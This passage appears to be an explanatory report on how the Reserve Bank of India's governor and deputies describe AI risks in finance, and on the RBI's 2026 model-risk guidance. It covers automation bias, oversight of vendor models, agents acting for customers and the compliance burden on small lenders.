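This risk can arise without anybody choosing it. For example, a loan officer might have to review 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves under two and a half minutes for each. Overruling the model takes longer than the one click needed to agree with it, and the officer will get the blame if the borrower then defaults. The officer may soon approve whatever the model recommends, and new staff who have never assessed a loan themselves may not notice when it is wrong. When a customer complains, the officer can blame the model, the model's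 team can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the bank's data.

Malhotra didn't explain why he ranked this risk so high, but a good reason is that people have to catch the other problems. An alert employee might notice that a model keeps refusing sound businesses from one town. If employees don't really check the model's decisions, the bias continues, and the bank's records still show that a person approved each one.

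Careful review also costs money, so a lender that closely examines every small loan loses some of the saving from automation. It could instead concentrate its reviews on refusals, borderline scores and a random sample of the rest. Malhotra did not discuss this trade-off in the speech.

### A fall in AI-related share prices

At the Kautilya Economic Conclave in October 2026, Malhotra listed high AI valuations among five global concerns, along with public debt, borrowing by non-bank financial firms, private credit and cyber threats. Dey (2026) reports in *AI investment boom supports markets, but slowdown could trigger sharp repricing* that Malhotra said the boom had supported world markets, so weaker investment or earnings could cause share prices to fall sharply. This risk comes from the money flowing into AI companies and would exist even if no Indian bank used AI. He had given a similar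 warning in the June stability report, according to The Week's *What the latest RBI Financial Stability Report says about the Indian economy* (2026).

That report explains how the damage could spread. A small group of AI-related companies increasingly drives several stock markets, and foreigners' holdings of US shares grew from $7.5 trillion in March 2020 to $21 trillion in March 2026. A fall in share prices would therefore make investors in many countries poorer. The largest AI spenders have also borrowed heavily over the past two years to build data centres and buy equipment. Banks may be exposed indirectly, because they lend to the private credit funds and other firms that finance the boom.

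Yet Malhotra thought a correction in rich countries might bring capital to India. The press accounts give little of his reasoning, but a likely explanation is in a Reserve Bank of India report. Foreign investors withdrew $30.7 billion from Indian shares between January and 12 June 2026, already more than the record $18.9 billion they withdrew in all of 2025. The report attributes this to expensive shares, slower earnings growth and a "lack of AI trade", meaning that India has few companies that investors can use to bet on AI. If AI shares lost their appeal, some of that money could return.

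This seems plausible for a gradual decline. In a panic, investors tend to sell risky assets everywhere, and according to the same report, emerging economies saw larger outflows during the West Asia conflict than in previous crises. Indian shares also remain more expensive, relative to earnings, than those of comparable countries. India could therefore lose capital first and gain it later, if at all. Malhotra said only that the effect "may" be positive, and IANS reports that he saw no imminent signs of stress.

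### What his colleagues had already said

In October 2024, Malhotra's predecessor, Shaktikanta Das, devoted a paragraph of *Central banking at crossroads* to AI. Sankar gave a whole speech on responsible AI a year later. The table compares the risks each named.

| Risk | Das, October 2024 | Sankar, October 2025 | Malhotra, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and exclusion | No | Yes | Yes |
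| Concentration and herding | A few dominant providers | Similar trading models | Both |
| A bank's dependence on its vendor | Not separately | No | Yes |
| Privacy | Data breaches | Manipulative use of behavioural data | Excessive collection, storage and reuse |
| Cyber risk | More exposure to cyberattacks | Not among his listed risks | Attacks on the AI itself |
| Loss of human judgement | No | Over-reliance and unclear responsibility | Yes, perhaps the most important |

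Opacity is the only danger all three described in much the same way, and concern about it looks like the RBI's settled view. Bias and human responsibility were also part of the RBI's message before FIBAC. Sankar raised both, and Informist's *RBI Swaminathan flags opportunities risks of AI use in finance* reports that Swaminathan told an audience in April 2026 that institutions couldn't outsource responsibility to an algorithm, vendor or platform. Malhotra added more detail on vendors and on attacks against models. Das didn't mention bias, but that doesn't mean much because he had only a few sentences for the subject.

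Sankar also mentioned job losses and the fear that superintelligent machines could make human existence irrelevant, though he chose not to dwell on the second. Neither is on Malhotra's list. Malhotra may have said so little about AI's dangers that year because Sankar, his deputy, had covered them at the Global Fintech Fest on 7 October 2025, the day before Malhotra's keynote there.

### AI agents that act for customers

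Neither of Malhotra's main prepared speeches of August and September 2026 discusses AI agents that act for customers. Swaminathan has since discussed them in a speech that the RBI published on 7 December. IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reports his example of a customer who asks an AI assistant to analyse a month's spending. He asked whether that request also authorises the assistant to buy something or move money.

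Malhotra's warning about human judgement concerns a bank that uses a model and remains responsible for the resulting decisions. When an AI agent makes payments for a customer, the customer chooses the agent, and the bank may know nothing about it. The agent could make a payment the customer never intended and still pass an ordinary identity check, because it may be using the customer's genuine credentials. Swaminathan wanted institutions to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits, and let customers monitor, restrict or withdraw its authority.

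The RBI's advisories had already covered agents inside firms' systems. According to KPMG, they advise firms to treat such an agent as a privileged user, give it only the access it needs, require approval for certain actions and log everything it does. A bank can't impose all of these controls on an assistant that runs on a customer's phone.

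## What does he ask of firms, and what do the RBI's rules require?

Malhotra told bankers at FIBAC that the RBI had chosen broad principles over detailed instructions for AI because a large bank running its own models faces different risks from a small bank using a vendor's off-the-shelf product. A month later he described the RBI's approach to fintech firms as "same activity, same risk, same regulatory treatment", whoever performs the activity. He added that the RBI regulates lightly while an innovation is young and its risks are contained, and steps in when the activity grows large enough to threaten the financial system or when the treatment of consumers requires it.

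Equal treatment and a light touch can conflict. Suppose a bank and a young fintech firm both use AI to screen applicants for small loans. Equal treatment would put both under the same rules, while a light touch would spare the fintech firm until it grew. But a wrongful rejection harms an applicant just as much when the firm is small. Malhotra's exception for consumer conduct would let the RBI act here, but he didn't say how much harm would justify it.

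### Five priorities for banks

The RBI's rules on models were still in draft when Malhotra spoke at FIBAC. He asked every institution to treat five things as immediate priorities anyway:

- Keep a complete inventory of the AI systems in use, including those inside vendors' products.
- Have the board approve an AI governance policy that makes people accountable for outcomes, and not only for buying the technology.
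- Be ready to give reasons when AI makes a decision with serious consequences for a customer, above all when it refuses a loan or flags fraud.
- Stress-test AI systems and "red-team" them, which means attacking them deliberately to find weaknesses, both before deployment and periodically afterwards.
- Preserve meaningful human oversight wherever an AI error could cause material harm to a customer or to financial stability.

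The inventory is the natural place to start, because a bank can't test or explain a system it doesn't know it has. Purchasing records may not show every AI system, since a software update can add an AI feature to a product the bank bought years ago. The last priority is narrow enough that a bank could let AI sort its internal mail without supervision and still comply.

For AI that banks buy, Malhotra wanted contracts to include a right to audit, a right to explanation and a credible plan for replacing the vendor or the model.

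### What he asks of fintech firms, and what he offers

At the Global Fintech Fest in September 2026, Malhotra asked fintech firms to handle customer data as a trustee handles assets held for somebody else. He said they should collect it for a clear purpose, use it strictly within the customer's consent and protect it as if it were their own. A trustee normally may not profit from the assets without permission, but Malhotra did not go that far. He objected to firms that treat data as a way to make money first and a responsibility second, which leaves some room for making money from it.

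The RBI had proposed data rules in July. *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (ANI, 2026) reports that regulated entities would need a board-level data governance committee and a single authoritative source for each item of data. The draft also covers data-sharing with third parties. A fintech firm that the RBI doesn't regulate would therefore be affected by these rules mainly through its contracts with lenders.

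Malhotra also wanted a firm's responsibility to grow with its size. He said a firm is "too significant to be careless" once it has so many payments, loans or users that a disruption could hurt the financial system, and that it then has to invest in resilience, continuity plans and cybersecurity. He named no threshold, so a growing firm must judge for itself when it has reached that point.

The RBI has since been more specific about companies that run payment systems. Its *Notifications* page lists new Master Directions on cyber resilience for non-bank operators, dated 5 November 2026. *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) reports that the directions include annual system audits and are meant to address vulnerabilities that AI creates.

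Malhotra also warned firms against building a business in the gaps between regulatory categories, or growing first and dealing with the rules later. An example might be a company that calls itself a technology supplier while its software in effect decides who gets a bank's loans. He said such firms are eventually brought under the rules, with much greater harm to them and to their customers' trust.

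In return he offered early contact with the regulator. In the RBI's regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a new product on real customers under controlled conditions before a full launch, and firms can now apply at any time. A trial can show whether customers understand a voice-payment service, or how often a fraud model blocks legitimate payments. It shows less about a lending model, because borrowers may take a year or more to default. It also can't show herding, which appears only when many firms use similar models.

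The other part of the offer is the RBI's recognition of self-regulatory organisations, which set standards, promote responsible conduct and represent their members to the RBI. Malhotra announced the recognition of the United FinTech Forum that day, two years after the RBI recognised the first such organisation. These organisations can influence firms that the RBI doesn't supervise. Their members know their own products well, but also have an obvious interest in lenient standards.

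### From a draft on credit to guidance on all models

The RBI's first attempt at rules covered only lending. Its draft circular of 5 August 2024, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, dealt with the models that lenders use to select and score borrowers, set prices and provide for losses. The Statesman's *RBI asks fintech firms, digital payment cos to ensure responsible innovation* reports that a board committee would have had to approve every credit model and every later change. The circular was to take effect within three months of issue.

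The FREE-AI Committee's report followed on 13 August 2025. Malhotra told bankers that the RBI's approach to AI rested on the committee's recommendations and on the model-risk rules then in draft. But the recommendations don't bind banks until the RBI turns them into rules. In September 2026 Malhotra still described a comprehensive AI governance framework for finance as work in progress.

On 24 June 2026 the RBI published a new and much broader draft. The RBI explained in *RBI issues draft 'Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management'* (2026) that firms now used models across many kinds of business and decisions. It took comments for a month and issued the final guidance on 3 December.

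EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) matches the June draft on which firms the rules cover, how firms grade and approve models, how they check vendors' models, and what power people keep over automated decisions. The RBI seems to have changed little on these points after the consultation. The rules changed more between 2024 and 2026. They now cover every type of model, but the board committee has to approve only those with a high risk rating.

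It is less clear how binding the guidance is. The RBI wrote in its June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), that the purpose was to assist firms. Most of the draft's provisions use "should", and the RBI's directions prevail wherever they conflict with it. The RBI's November cybersecurity rules for payment operators are directions, a firmer instrument. EconoTimes mentions neither a start date nor a penalty for the final version of the guidance.

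A bank would still be unwise to treat the guidance as optional, because an RBI inspector who finds an untested lending model now has a published standard to cite. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, uses the word "enforced" for the framework in its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026).

### What a firm has to do with its models

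The guidance applies to banks of every kind, from foreign banks to rural co-operatives, and to NBFCs of every size. It also covers credit information companies and companies that buy bad loans. Most of the details below come from the June draft, and the RBI may have changed some of them in December.

The RBI defines a model broadly. *RBI's Draft Model Risk Management Guidelines, 2026* (2026), a legal commentary for NBFCs, points out that even a spreadsheet counts if its output materially affects decisions. The RBI's example is a spreadsheet that calculates the interest rate on a loan. A firm must list all its models, use only those on the list, and keep retired models on it for at least ten years.

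Each firm then sorts its models into risk tiers. It considers how much depends on a model, how hard the model is to understand and how it could affect customers. For AI, it also considers how far staff rely on the output and how much the system does on its own. A firm can't let one factor cancel out another, so a simple model used to decide thousands of loans isn't low-risk just because it is simple. The board's risk management committee must approve high-risk models, while the firm can delegate approval of the rest. Since firms choose the tiers themselves, and a lower tier means less work, the rules depend partly on RBI inspectors to challenge those choices.

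People who did not build the model and do not own or use it must validate it before deployment, periodically afterwards, and whenever it changes. They check its data, assumptions and performance. A firm that buys a model must arrange this validation even if the vendor supplies a certificate.

The guidance matches Malhotra's speeches most closely on human oversight. People must be able to intervene in an AI system, override it, suspend it or switch it off. Firms also have to account for reviewers' fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer. Under the draft, reviewers need enough expertise to challenge the model. Firms can choose whether a person approves each decision or monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong.

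### A shopkeeper's refused loan

Suppose a small co-operative bank buys a credit model, and the model refuses a shopkeeper who wants ₹200,000 to buy stock.

Before buying the model, the bank should have checked the vendor's credibility, the model's method and the data behind it. A model trained on salaried borrowers in large cities may be inaccurate for a village shop. The contract should give the bank enough technical documentation to validate the model, let both the bank and the RBI audit it, and provide for continuity and exit. The bank should then have listed the model and graded its risk. A model that decides loans by itself would probably count as high-risk, so the risk committee should have reviewed the validation report and approved the model.

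The validation protects the shopkeeper most. The bank could run the model on past borrowers whose repayment record it knows, and see how many reliable shopkeepers the model would have refused. The draft also calls for a fairness assessment, tests on unusual cases and a fallback in case the model fails.

Malhotra said a borrower who is refused a loan is entitled to know why, but the RBI's June draft does not require the bank to tell them. In the draft, the RBI asks banks to make a model's outputs explainable "to the extent required for the business process", with higher standards for decisions that significantly affect customers. Banks set those standards themselves. The RBI's separate rules on lenders' conduct, which the draft leaves in force, may require the bank to give the borrower an explanation.

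The shopkeeper can complain through the bank's grievance process, which should cover customer-facing models. If the application went through a chatbot, the bank should have disclosed that the chatbot was an AI system, explained its limitations and offered a human on request. But if a loan officer reads the result off a screen, those duties may not apply, and the shopkeeper may never learn that a model was involved.

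Now suppose the refusal was a mistake. The shop had no UPI receipts for two months while its owner was in hospital, and the vendor's updated model treated the gap as a collapse in sales. The bank is responsible for this error even though the vendor caused it. It should have assessed the update before using it and, if the change was material, validated and approved the model again. An officer with the power to override the model could look at the hospital dates and grant the loan. The bank may be able to recover money from the vendor under their contract. The draft sets no deadline for the bank to reply to the shopkeeper, and it provides no compensation or right to a fresh decision.

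The draft seems to go further in one sentence, under which a firm should not use any model that harms consumers. Taken literally, this would rule out every credit model, since they all lead lenders to reject some people who would have repaid. The RBI presumably means more serious or systematic harm, but the draft doesn't define "harm".

### Objections to the rules

The cost of compliance could hit small lenders hardest, because much of the work is the same however many loans a model is used to assess. To take invented figures, suppose validation and record-keeping cost a lender ₹950,000 a year, and automation saves it ₹950 per applicant. With 100,000 applicants a year, the lender would lose only ₹9.50 of that saving on each. With 1,000, it would lose the whole saving and might sensibly go on assessing people by hand. *RBI's Draft Model Risk Management Guidance*, a newsletter from All About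 Fintech, calls the ten-year retention rule alone "a major records-management project".

Under the RBI's draft, firms should apply the guidance in proportion to their size and complexity, and low-risk models need less testing and no committee approval. But the risk committee must give extra oversight to every purchased model, whatever its tier, so a small bank that buys a simple model would face more oversight than a large bank that builds the same one in-house. This partly takes the relief away from smaller banks, which Malhotra expected to get most of their AI from vendors.

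Some small lenders may not have a risk committee. According to *Control and Assurance Functions for NBFCS* (2026), the RBI proposed in the same month to make one compulsory only for NBFCs with assets of at least ₹50 billion. The model guidance still covers smaller NBFCs, and it assigns approval of high-risk models to that committee. The full board could presumably approve them instead, though the draft doesn't specify this.

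Vendors may also refuse to open their models to inspection. All About Fintech describes the contract terms as a real constraint on vendors who prefer secrecy. A large bank can threaten to buy elsewhere, but a co-operative bank dealing with a global AI company probably can't. The draft allows for this. DSCI explains that a lender whose vendor discloses too little must identify and reduce the resulting risks, for example by restricting how it uses the model. This keeps AI available to small banks but weakens the pressure on vendors to disclose. A bank can still learn a good deal about a model it can't inspect by feeding it past and invented applications and comparing the answers. It might find that the model rejects most applications from shops in one district, but it wouldn't learn the reason.

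Complex models remain hard to explain even when the vendor cooperates. The RBI accepts this in the draft and asks for compensating controls, such as more frequent validation, checks on outputs before they are used, and limits on the model's use. These controls are reasonable for a fraud model, because the bank can call the customer to check whether an alert was right. They work less well for lending, because the bank never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A simpler model whose decisions are easier to explain may be better there, even if it is slightly less accurate.

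The draft guidance doesn't directly cover fintech firms without an RBI licence. It does make a lender accountable for any outside model it uses or relies on, so it indirectly covers many models from the lender's partners. But a fintech app might screen out applicants before a lender sees them, and those people would have no bank decision to complain about. The lender arguably relies on the app's screening, but the draft doesn't address this case.

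The list also omits non-bank payment operators, although the RBI regulates them. Under the guidance, a bank that uses AI to block suspicious payments has to validate the system, but a payment company using the same system does not. This seems to conflict with Malhotra's principle of equal treatment for the same activity.

The guidance also fits single models better than AI agents. A validator tests a model by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. An agent might read a customer's email, fetch records, run a credit model and then send money, with each step affecting the next. The sequence could go wrong even if every component passed its own test. The June draft would help in part, because it counts greater autonomy towards a higher risk tier, requires the inventory to record which models depend on one another, and requires a way for staff to shut a system down. But it never mentions agents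 or specifies which actions need a person's approval. The RBI's cybersecurity advisories do cover agents, so they are more useful here.

Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* reports that the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies excluded generative and agentic AI when they revised their equivalent model-risk guidance in April 2026, although banks' other duties still apply to such systems. The RBI included generative AI in its draft, with safeguards against invented answers and against users who try to manipulate the system. It has also said that it may add further requirements for AI. Days after the final guidance came out, IANS reported that Swaminathan had asked whether accountability would remain "just as clear" as machines gained autonomy, so the RBI apparently doesn't consider the matter settled.
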